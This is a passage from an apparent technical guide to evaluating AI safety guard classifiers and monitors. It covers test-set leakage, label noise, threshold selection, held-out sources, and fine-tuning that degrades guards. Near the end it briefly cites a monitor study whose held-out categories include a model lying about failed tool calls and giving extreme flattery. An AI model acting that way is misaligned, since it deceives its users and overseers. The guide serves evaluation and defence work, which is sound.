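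The larger set gives better evidence but doesn't settle whether the original guard meets the limit. The guard caught 438 of the set's 573 unsafe items, just above the required 436, but the 95% confidence interval for its recall, 0.728 to 0.797, includes values below the limit. A stricter rule would accept a model only if the whole interval were within the tolerance. Even the fine-tuned guard with its probe would narrowly fail this rule, because the interval around its recall of 0.792 starts at about 0.757.

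The labels add more uncertainty. They come from a language model, which disagreed with human annotators on about 7% of the items in the source dataset. This disagreement rate is as large as the highest over-block rate the rule allows.

The fine-tuned guard might also have passed with a higher threshold. At the threshold used, 0.5, its recall was at least 4 points above the minimum and its over-block rate was at most 1.5 points above the maximum. Sandoval and Topcu don't report results at other thresholds.

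A team can work out beforehand how many prompts such a rule needs. Suppose the two models disagree on 11% of harmful prompts, as in the McNemar example, and their true recalls are equal. The paired standard error is then $\sqrt{0.11/n}$. To have an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lies above a 5-point loss, the margin must be 2.8 standard errors wide, which takes

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.11}{0.05^2} \approx 345$$

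harmful prompts. With a margin of 2 points, it takes about 2,200.

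## How can a shared test split favour one model?

Scoring two models on the same texts cancels out the luck of which texts are in the sample, but not an advantage that only one model has, such as having trained on some of those texts. A larger test split doesn't remove that advantage and only makes the false difference more statistically significant.

Suppose a model has memorised a share $q$ of the harmful test texts and flags all of them, and its recall on the others is $r$. Its measured recall is then

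$$q + (1-q)\,r$$

Take the recalls at 1% FPR from the earlier table of baselines. If 20% of the harmful test texts leak, the results depend on which models saw them:

| Models that memorised the leaked texts | Original | Published guard | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 57% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned only | 42% | 57% | 76% |
| Original and fine-tuned | 54% | 57% | 76% |
| Published guard only | 42% | 66% | 70% |

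The true gain from fine-tuning is 28 points. The measured gain rises to 34 if only the fine-tuned model trained on the leaked test texts, and falls to 22 if the original model had already memorised them and the fine-tuned model retained them. If the texts leaked to the published guard, the fine-tuned model's measured lead over it falls from 13 points to 4. These are worst cases because they assume that a model correctly classifies every text it trained on, which rarely happens.

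### How much do leaks inflate a score?

The best controlled measurements come from tables of numbers and categories, not from text. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a random 20% of the test rows, with their labels, into the training data of three kinds of classifier. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran similar experiments on 2,047 datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Both also tried other ways of letting test data influence training. These are the average increases in AUC:

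| Mistake | Sharma, 8 datasets | Roth, up to 2,047 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising features with the test rows included | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Copying test rows into the training data | 0.015 | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Choosing features with the help of test labels | 0.019 | 0.001, or 0.018 with many features per row |
| Replacing categories by averages of labels, test labels included | 0.024 | 0.021 |
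| Stopping training at the best test score | – | 0.008 |
| Reporting the best of ten configurations on the test data | – | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds on the test data | – | 0.045 |

The large effects come from mistakes that expose test labels or whole test rows. For a probe, this suggests that choosing the layer by its test score is a more serious mistake than including the test prompts when standardising the activations, which is mostly harmless.

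It's unclear how far these effect sizes carry over to text. Sharma didn't test neural networks or near-copies, and Roth calls the extension to text an open question. In both studies, copies helped flexible models most. In Sharma's experiments, they raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 and that of logistic regression by 0.007. A fine-tuned language model can memorise far more than a random forest, but it may be trained on each example only once or twice. The AUC had little room to rise on datasets where it was already near 1, and the same would be true of a guard's score on an easy benchmark.

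None of these experiments covers exposure during pre-training, which differs because benchmark prompts on web pages often appear without their labels. A language model may therefore have memorised a prompt's wording and still have to work out its label.

### Four ways to deal with copies

The quickest check is for exact matches. The evaluator converts every text to the same Unicode form, puts it in lower case, collapses repeated spaces and computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the result. Any test text whose hash matches that of a training text is a copy, but this check misses copies that differ by even a comma.

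An n-gram search finds partial copies. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of $n$ words and calculates the containment of a test text $t$ in a training text $d$:

$$C(t,d) = \frac{|G(t)\cap G(d)|}{|G(t)|}$$

Here $G(t)$ is the set of runs in $t$. "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi network" has nine words, so it has seven runs of three words. A training text that reads "please tell me how do I get into my neighbour's wifi" contains six of them, so the containment is 6/7, or 0.86. A paraphrase such as "ways to use next door's internet without the password" contains none of the seven runs, and neither does a translation.

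Embeddings can catch paraphrases. An embedding model turns each text into a vector that roughly represents its meaning. For each test text, one finds the training text with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A person then reads the closest pairs. A multilingual embedding model can also find translations. But the method may miss text in disguised spelling, and it will place "how to pick a lock" near "how to stop someone picking a lock", though these may need different verdicts. No fixed similarity threshold separates copies from texts on the same topic.

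Splitting by group prevents the problem within a team's own data. The steps are:

1. Link any two texts that are related in the ways described earlier, such as by a shared user or template, or that an n-gram or embedding search identifies as near-copies.
2. Treat everything connected by a chain of links as one group, even if the two ends of the chain look different.
3. Assign whole groups at random to training, validation or test, while keeping the share of harmful texts similar.

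If a request has ten variants and the team sends two thirds of all texts to training at random, the chance that a variant in the test split has at least one other variant in training is $1 - (1/3)^9$, or more than 99.99%. Grouping variants so that they stay in the same split reduces this chance to zero, but only for variants that someone recorded as related or a search matched. It also can't help with copies that arrive later in a public dataset.

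### Two audits of guard models

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (September 2026), Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin audited their own guard, a model for Russian and English with 0.6 billion parameters. While building the training data, they had searched for runs of three words that overlapped with four of their test sets, including Aegis-2.0, a public English benchmark. After training, they searched all 736,803 training texts again and found overlap with 21.3% of the 1,964 Aegis-2.0 test prompts. They counted 176 verbatim copies with real content.

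The removal rule varied between stages of the work. The stage that supplied most of the data deleted only exact copies of at least 40 characters and flagged near-copies for later review. A stricter rule, based on runs of four characters, removed 92% to 96% of the candidate texts. Another deleted too many harmless texts that the team had matched to harmful ones on the same topic.

Oblakov and colleagues then removed the overlapping test prompts and scored the guard on the rest:

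| Test prompts | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,964 | 0.8229 |
| Without exact copies | 1,765 | 0.8230 |
| Without prompts at or above 50% containment | 1,570 | 0.809 |

The guard must have scored about 0.82 on the exact copies too, so training on them doesn't seem to have helped. Some of the training labels may also have differed from the test labels, and memorising those would have hurt. The near-copies were easier. If the stricter cut also removed the exact copies, it removed about 195 further prompts, and the guard must have done better on those than on the rest. Memorisation should help most with exact copies, so it's more likely that the near-copies were easier because they share familiar templates.

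Rescoring is much less informative on their Russian prompt-injection set, where the audit found 27.1% overlap. The guard missed only 4 of the 4,417 attacks, so its recall stays at 0.999 whichever prompts one removes. The remaining prompts may also overlap with the guard's training data, because the team had trained it on data from the same source and had made disguised versions of some prompts, for example by swapping keyboard layouts, that a word search can't recognise. Oblakov and colleagues accept that 0.999 isn't an independent estimate.

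The search in the same audit missed a translation. It found only 0.07% overlap in the English prompt-injection set, which is a translation of the same 4,417 Russian items. The search did pass a basic check for copies in one language. Test texts planted in the training data scored a containment of 1.0, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off scored at least 0.70.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, used embeddings instead. StepGuard checks AI agents' actions, such as sending an email, before the agent carries them out. For every test item, they found the nearest training item, first by the user's instruction and then by the descriptions of the available tools. On each of the five benchmarks, at least 99.7% of test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to every training instruction. The average test instruction was also less similar to its nearest training instruction than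 training instructions were to one another.

The tool descriptions overlapped more. On a benchmark called R-Judge, between 25% and 29% of test items had a similarity of at least 0.90. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this mattered by removing the 186 training examples with the most similar tools and retraining an early version of the guard. Average F1 rose from 80.9% to 81.1%. Retraining gives better evidence than a similarity score because it measures the effect of the overlap directly. But F1 rose by 4.2 points on one benchmark and fell by 3.6 on another, and each version was trained only once. That variation could easily hide a real effect of a point or two.

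### Did a rival train on the test items?

A team can search its own training data for test examples, but it can seldom search a rival's. Sometimes the rival's documentation shows whether its training data included them. Oblakov and colleagues mark one of NVIDIA's guards as compromised on Aegis-2.0 because its training data came partly from that benchmark. That guard had the highest F1 of fifteen guards on the benchmark's prompts, but only by 0.87 to 0.86.

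When a rival model's training data is undocumented, evaluators often compare its results on familiar and unfamiliar texts. A large drop on the unfamiliar texts suggests contamination, but it can have other causes. Two recent examples show how hard these are to rule out.

*GuardNet* reports that protectai-v2, a prompt-injection detector with 184 million parameters, had an F1 of 1.000 on one test set and 0.000 on another, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. The set with the perfect score contains 50 items that a language model wrote for the GuardNet project, so the detector can't have trained on them, although the language model may have reproduced well-known attacks. The other set is JailbreakBench, whose harmful half consists of plain requests, such as one for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. A detector built to find injected instructions has no particular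 reason to flag these requests.

The 0.000 itself is also doubtful. *GuardNet* presents it as the best F1 over all thresholds, but half of the 200 texts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give 0.667. The detector ranked these texts poorly, with an AUC of 0.600, and flagged almost none of them at its usual threshold, as one would expect from a tool used for the wrong task.

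The stronger example is Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests contamination as one explanation but says the results can't prove it.

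Accuracy is a poor measure here because the two sets have different mixtures. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that never flagged anything would fall from 38% to 7%. Recall avoids this problem. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the published totals narrow it down:

| | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
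|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

(These ranges assume 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts overall. Young's breakdown by source doesn't add up to those totals, but they do reproduce the published accuracies.)

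Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly moved, so the change in the mixture of prompts can explain the whole loss. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however, caught far fewer of the new prompts, which has at least three possible explanations.

A guard may have been trained on the public prompts, or it may have learned to recognise their style, since most of the harmful ones are jailbreaks that people had already shared online. A guard that has learned what such jailbreaks look like will catch these prompts even if it has never seen them, which is a real but narrow skill.

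The labels may also reflect a different definition of harm from the one the guards' developers use. One of Young's examples of a new prompt is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" In another, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a database. Either could be part of an attack, but a guard given only the question could reasonably classify it as safe. Young reports very high agreement between annotators on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This shows that the annotators applied one definition of harm consistently, but not that the guards' developers use the same one.

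Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts, and Granite Guardian 3.2 ranks first on this measure. But it correctly flagged only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, and it wrongly flagged about 26% of the harmless ones. A small drop is useful only if recall is good to begin with, because a guard that flagged texts by tossing a coin would have no drop in recall.

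### Choosing a model by its test score

The test split can also favour the fine-tuned model even when none of its texts have leaked into the training data. If a team scores ten fine-tuned checkpoints on the test split and reports the best, part of that checkpoint's lead is luck, because the original model is usually scored only once.

Suppose 200 of the test messages are harmful, the ten checkpoints are equally good, and any two disagree on 11% of the harmful messages, as in the McNemar example. The difference in recall between two checkpoints then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.11/200}$, or 2.3 points, and each checkpoint contributes $2.3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.7. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 2.6 points better than it is.

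Roth's results suggest that inflation grows only slowly as more seeds are tried. For random forests, the best of 5, 10 and 100 seeds had AUCs 0.012, 0.016 and 0.026 above the average. The figure for ten seeds was 0.045 in a separate experiment in the same work, so the exact size is uncertain. The figure of 0.040 for the best of ten configurations is measured against a configuration picked at random, so some of the increase is real improvement. Roth estimates that about 90% of the increase is luck at the typical dataset size and about 10% with 10,000 rows.

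*GuardNet* compared eight versions of its detector on the same 50 items and also adjusted the final version's threshold on them. That version had an F1 of 0.92 on those items and 0.71 on JailbreakBench. The gap combines the effect of choosing the version and threshold on the 50 items with the effect of testing on a different kind of text, so it doesn't measure either effect alone.

Choosing only a threshold on the test set may do little harm if the set is large and the default threshold already suits it. Oblakov and colleagues chose the best threshold for each of three test sets using that same set, and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "safe" and "unsafe") rose by at most 0.003. On one group of 945 chatbot replies, only 61 of them harmful, it rose by 0.061. Some of that gain may come from a real mismatch between the default threshold and this kind of text, but there is no way to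 tell how much, because the researchers used the same replies to choose the threshold and measure the result.

### When the teacher also marks the test

Teams often use a large language model to label their data because human labels are expensive. If the same model labels both the training and the test split, the classifier learns to repeat the labelling model's mistakes during fine-tuning, and those mistakes count as correct on the test.

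Here is an invented example with 1,000 test texts, of which the teacher has labelled 80 wrongly:

| | Mistakes on the 920 texts the teacher got right | Mistakes on the 80 it got wrong | True accuracy | Accuracy by the teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85 | 15 | 90% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned model | 40 | 60 | 90% | 94% |

The two models are equally accurate, but the fine-tuned one appears to be 9 points better. On the 80 mislabelled texts, the original is marked wrong for 65 correct verdicts, and the fine-tuned model is marked right for 60 incorrect ones.

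Mistakes that have nothing to do with either model have the opposite effect. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $a(1-e) + (1-a)e$. The measured difference between two models is therefore

$$(a_1 - a_0)(1 - 2e)$$

Random errors in the test labels make a true gain look smaller. If 7% of labels were wrong, about the rate at which Sandoval and Topcu's labelling model disagreed with people, a true gain of 10 points would be measured as 8.6. Errors that the test labels share with the training data can instead produce a measured gain when there is no true one.

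Using a different source of test labels avoids the problem. The test labels used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, for example, can't have been the teacher's own verdicts, because the teacher's recall on them was only 0.736.

A shared definition of harm can give a milder advantage. StepGuard's training data follows the risk categories of ATBench, which is also one of its test sets. On ATBench, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 65.9% for the general model GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was ahead by about 3 points on the two other benchmarks that judge an agent's complete record of actions. The shared categories are a plausible reason for StepGuard's lead on ATBench, and a search for copied text wouldn't detect this kind of overlap.

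HiveTraceGuard-Pro shows a similar pattern. It ranks third of 35 guards across all nineteen benchmark groups, but fifth without the three groups its developers wrote. Those three groups test Russian, which many rivals handle less well, so the difference in rank doesn't necessarily come from the labels.

### How reliable are the labels?

Even careful annotators often disagree about whether a text is harmful. Oblakov and colleagues collect published figures for three datasets used to train guards. Annotators agreed about 74% of the time for Aegis. For WildGuard's data, kappa was between 0.55 and 0.72. If the two labels are equally common, a kappa of 0.6 means that two annotators agree on 80% of texts. PolyGuard's data had values of 0.46 and 0.94 on a comparable scale. With these levels of agreement, it is hard to believe that 99% of the final labels are right, although the figures aren't error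 rates, since a majority vote can correct one annotator's mistake.

Harmful texts mislabelled as harmless matter most at low false positive rates (FPRs). Suppose a classifier scores every harmful text above every harmless one, but 2% of the texts labelled harmless are harmful and score like the other harmful texts. To keep the measured FPR at 1%, the threshold has to be above the scores of half of these mislabelled texts. It then also excludes half of the correctly labelled harmful texts, so the measured recall is 50% even though the classifier ranks the texts perfectly. The share of harmful texts among those labelled harmless must be well below the target FPR for the measured recall to be meaningful.

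A team needs to relabel only part of the test set. When two models are compared at fixed thresholds, only the texts they classify differently can affect the gap between them. In the McNemar example, those are 110 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. Among the harmless texts used to set the thresholds, it makes sense to check the few hundred that each model scores highest. The people who relabel shouldn't know which model flagged which text. Checking only the fine-tuned model's apparent mistakes would correct wrong labels that count against it but leave those that count against the original model.

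### Keeping a test set unused

A team that checks its test results every week and keeps only the changes that helped is also selecting by test score, even if it never compares ten checkpoints at once.

There is limited evidence on how much this inflates published results. Roth cites a 2019 experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which Roth takes as evidence that years of reusing the old test set had inflated scores. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new photographs were slightly harder. The models that did best on the old set also tended to do best on the new one, which wouldn't happen if their lead had come mainly from reuse. Young's comparison has the same ambiguity.

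The simplest protection is a sealed test set that nobody uses until the model and threshold are final. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development and scored the finished guard on them once. It caught 91% of the attacks in users' messages, about the same share as on the development sets. But it wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless replies, compared with 4% and 19% on those sets.

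That result was useful, but as they point out, it doesn't measure the effect of reuse, because the sealed replies are all continuations of role-play, unlike those in the other sets. To separate the effect of reuse from that of a change in material, a team should draw the sealed set at random from the same pool as the regular test split, keeping groups of related texts together.

A log of evaluations takes almost no effort to keep, and it at least lets readers see whether a score came from the first attempt or the fiftieth. Each entry needs the date, the model version, the data, the threshold, the result and any decision that followed. Oblakov and colleagues didn't record how often they had used their development sets, so they could say only that those results "may therefore be optimistic".

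Fresh texts are the best check once a test split has been in use for a while. After training StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues selected 100 agent records and had people inspect each one. The records came from NVIDIA, not from the system that generated StepGuard's training data. StepGuard classified 82% of them correctly, compared with 57% for the better of two rival guards, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

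Both the original and the fine-tuned model should score the fresh texts. Suppose recall on the old test split was 42% before fine-tuning and 70% after, a gain of 28 points. If recall on the fresh texts is 34% before and 61% after, the fresh texts are probably harder, but the gain is almost the same at 27 points. If recall is 41% before and 52% after, most of the original gain was specific to the old split. The comparison works best if the same people collect and label the fresh texts in the same way as the old ones, so that the two sets differ as little as possible except that nobody could have trained or tuned on the fresh texts.

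## Does the improvement hold on other data?

Testing on fresh texts from the same source can confirm that a gain doesn't depend on one test split, but it can't show whether the gain holds for a new group of users, another kind of attack or another language. Public safety datasets differ in format, length and choice of topics, so fine-tuning can teach a classifier to recognise where a text came from instead of whether it is harmful. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the original model had, which a test on the new data alone won't reveal.

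### When the source gives away the label

Suppose a team trains a classifier on 5,000 harmful prompts from a red-teaming exercise and 5,000 harmless emails from its archive. Nearly all the emails end with a signature, and none of the prompts do. The classifier can score almost perfectly by looking for a signature, both in training and on a test split from the same two sources. If it does this, it will pass a harmful request in a signed email and flag a harmless question typed into a chat window. Removing duplicates doesn't help, because looking for a signature also works on texts the classifier hasn't seen before.

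*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this problem on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful texts include blunt requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same system prompt, leaving 17. Six of these contain only harmful texts, five only harmless ones, and six both.

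In an earlier example, a classifier that recognised only the dataset had a pooled AUC of 0.90. The published sizes and proportions are enough to work out the figure for this collection. Suppose a classifier scores every text by the share of harmful texts in its dataset:

$$s(x) = P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{dataset of } x)$$

Its AUC would be about 0.97. Giving every text its dataset's majority label would be right about 90% of the time.

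Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, using a language model's activations. It was right 89.1% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when given features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active components). Always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time.

### Leaving out the tested dataset

Fomin's main classifiers are linear probes, not fine-tuned guard models. He tested them in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation mixes all the datasets and holds back a fifth of the texts at a time, so the training data includes other texts from the same dataset as each test text. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on 16 of the 17 datasets, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for each dataset.

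With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide. It fell to 0.912 when the tested dataset was absent from training. The share of misranked pairs therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Three other language models gave similar or worse results:

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, tested dataset left out | Published gap |
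|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The AUCs in the last row are 16.9 points apart, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.)

The losses were very uneven. For the six datasets with official test splits, the Llama probe's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was:

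| Dataset | Contents | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | harmful only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | harmless only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron is a collection of company emails, so its figures are false positive rates, which rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, which matters most for Deepset because its test split has only 116 texts.

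Some of the fall in AUC may come from differences in scale between probes rather than from worse ranking. The leave-one-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as a 0.6 from another. Cross-validation has less of this problem because its probes all train on nearly the same mixture. Fomin couldn't avoid pooling, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one label and so have no AUC of their own.

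The average gap between cross-validation and leave-one-out testing was still 12.5 points among the five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap either. That figure is probably for accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 8.4 points of AUC.

### How much of the gap comes from shortcuts?

A probe may do badly on a new dataset because it had relied on shortcuts, or because the dataset contains attacks unlike any in its training data. Fomin looked for shortcuts by checking which of the probe's weights depend on one dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the retention of the feature is

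$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a weight of 0.8 that drops to 0.1 without the Enron emails has a retention of at most 0.125. Of the 50 sparse features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 had a retention below 0.5. This cut-off for counting a feature as a shortcut is arbitrary, and the share of shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56% under other reasonable choices.

Switching off those 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features seem to carry the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap. Some of the gap surely comes from unfamiliar attacks, which no test within the old datasets could have covered.

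He then tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. These are the changes in average accuracy on the omitted datasets:

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weighting texts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 points |
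| Weighting by the inverse square root of the size | −0.5 points |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balancing harmful and harmless texts | 0.0 or −0.1 points |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

None of the remedies comes close to closing the gap. The second remedy's failure is the most informative. Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore overlap with those that identify harm. If all the malicious tool outputs in a collection come from one dataset, a feature that detects tool outputs helps identify both the dataset and the harm, and nothing in that collection shows which use is legitimate.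 Fomin did only a limited search for good settings, so better versions of these remedies may exist.

### Omitting sources in a before-and-after comparison

The same procedure works for fine-tuning, with the original model as the reference:

1. Combine sources that share authors, templates or system prompts, and treat each combination as one source.
2. Remove one source from the training and validation data, together with any near-copies of its texts in the other sources.
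3. Fine-tune the original model on what remains, using settings chosen in advance.
4. Match the thresholds of the two models on the same separate set of harmless texts, and compare their recall on the omitted source.
5. Go back to the original model and repeat for the next source.
6. Fine-tune once more on all the sources, and test that model on the same held-out texts from each.

Let $R_k(M)$ be a model's recall on source $k$. With $M_0$ as the original model, $M_{-k}$ as the one fine-tuned without source $k$ and $M_{\text{all}}$ as the one fine-tuned on everything, the two gains to compare are

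$$R_k(M_{\text{all}}) - R_k(M_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_k(M_{-k}) - R_k(M_0)$$

Here are invented recalls at 1% FPR for a team with four sources:

| Source | Original | Fine-tuned on all four | Fine-tuned without this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported user messages | 45% | 74% | 66% |
| Red-teaming exercise | 50% | 81% | 58% |
| Public jailbreaks | 62% | 85% | 71% |
| Machine-written prompts | 38% | 92% | 36% |
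| Average | 49% | 83% | 58% |

An ordinary test split would show a gain of 34 points, but when a source is left out of training, the average gain on that source is only 9 points. In the ordinary test, the classifier improves most on the machine-written prompts, but it doesn't improve on them at all when they are left out of training. These prompts probably share a template that the classifier learned to recognise.

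These results are easier to interpret than leave-one-out results for a probe alone, because the original guard's recall on the same requests helps show how hard they are. Fomin's probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when that set was absent from training. The low figure could mean either that the probe had learned the wrong thing or that the requests are hard, and hard requests would lower the original guard's recall too. The comparison would be unfair to the fine-tuned model on a public source that the original guard's developers had already trained on.

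A source with only harmful examples can still be used to measure recall, and one with only harmless examples can be used to measure FPR at the same thresholds. It's best not to pool scores from the different fine-tuned models into one AUC, for the same reason that Fomin's pooled figure is hard to interpret.

Four sources are too few to predict the gain on a fifth. The gains in the example are 21, 8, 9 and −2 points, and a t-interval for their average runs from −6 to 24. Adding more prompts from the same four sources would barely narrow it. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the interval is valid only if the sources are a random sample of everything the classifier might be used on.

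Combining related sources in the first step can change the result a lot. The probe caught 71% of AdvBench and HarmBench requests on average when Fomin left out the datasets one at a time, but 45% when he left out both together. Omitting one dataset is the right test if the claim is that the classifier can handle a new collection of a familiar kind of harm, while a claim that it can handle a new kind of harm requires omitting the whole category.

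The main drawback is the number of training runs: four sources require five rounds of fine-tuning, and 17 would require 18. Fomin's probes took minutes each, but he warns that the procedure could be impractical when fine-tuning takes a lot of compute. A team with resources for only one extra run should probably leave out the source with the most distinctive format. A quickly trained probe can't replace the guard in this test, because results don't carry over from one model to another. With InjecAgent left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

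### Does the fine-tuned model keep its old abilities?

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at an old one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A retention test checks for this by scoring both models on benchmarks for tasks the original model already handled.

*UniGuard* reports a retention test in which fine-tuning caused little loss of earlier performance. The researchers started with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which judges prompts and responses. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 labelled cases from public datasets in other formats, such as a long conversation or the log of an AI agent using tools. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard to give every version of a case the same verdict.

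On eight standard tests of prompts and responses, drawn from six datasets, F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points. The largest loss was 1.0 points and the largest gain was 0.3. Six of the eight tests use datasets that also supplied training cases, which could have hidden some forgetting. But F1 fell by an average of 0.38 points on those six and 0.28 on the other two, so this overlap doesn't seem to explain why the overall drop was small.

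The gains came on three harder benchmarks with formats or rules that the original guard wasn't built for:

| Benchmark | What the guard has to judge | F1, original | F1, plain fine-tuning | F1, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Logs of AI agents | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench | Agents' compliance with a stated policy | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench | Compliance with rules written by users | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 |

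The plain version is trained on the same data but without the new method's two additions to the loss. It achieves 32 of the 45 points of average gain, which makes it a useful baseline.

The size of these gains is hard to interpret. An F1 of 4.3 means the original guard missed nearly all the violations, perhaps because its scores on agent logs were all far below the threshold. If half the items in a benchmark are unsafe, a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7, slightly more than the fine-tuned guard's score on ATBench or PolicyGuardBench. A lower threshold on the original guard might have produced much of the improvement, and the published results don't rule this out because they include neither AUC nor FPR for these tests.

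### A case where fine-tuning damaged guards

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, reached a far more alarming result. They fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers. The training used LoRA with a rank of 8 and went through the data three times, which comes to fewer than 200 updates of the weights. None of the examples was harmful. Afterwards they gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its replies for words that indicate a refusal:

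| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Unclear replies before | Unclear replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

They also ran WildGuard on prompts from four public benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each attack succeeded. The success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, and it increased on all four benchmarks.

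Counting refusals is a strange way to test a classifier, whose job is to give a verdict. Before fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 refused only one of the 20 prompts, and 18 of its replies counted as unclear, which may well have included a reply of "unsafe". Attack success has a similar problem if it measures what the guard writes when someone uses it as a chatbot. Without verdicts, false positive rates or ROC curves, the study can't show how much worse the guards became at classification.

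The figures for Granite Guardian's activations are suspicious as well. After fine-tuning, the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations was exactly 0.00, and so were three other measures, including the similarity to the original activations. Hossain and colleagues interpret this as the complete collapse of the boundary between safe and unsafe. But a numerical fault that caused every activation to be recorded as zero would produce the same four values. Repeating the run in a different number format would help distinguish these explanations.

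Even so, the training plausibly did real damage. Alpaca teaches a model to carry out instructions, so a guard trained on it may start answering prompts instead of judging them. Reading the logits of the two verdict words would show whether the guard can still rank prompts by harm and has only lost its output format. *UniGuard* used labelled safety cases and kept classification as the training task, which probably explains much of the contrast. A team that trains a guard on anything else, such as a medical service's vocabulary, has a stronger reason to run a retention test.

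Hossain and colleagues also tested a remedy that adds a penalty to the loss when the activations for a small set of labelled safety prompts move away from their original values. With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts, and the attack success rate for WildGuard fell to 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning. These results depend on the same doubtful measures.

### Does more varied training data help?

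Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether training a classifier on more kinds of harm improves its performance on unfamiliar harm. They trained their own classifiers so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. The training set had about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They kept seven kinds of misbehaviour out of it, including replies to jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls.

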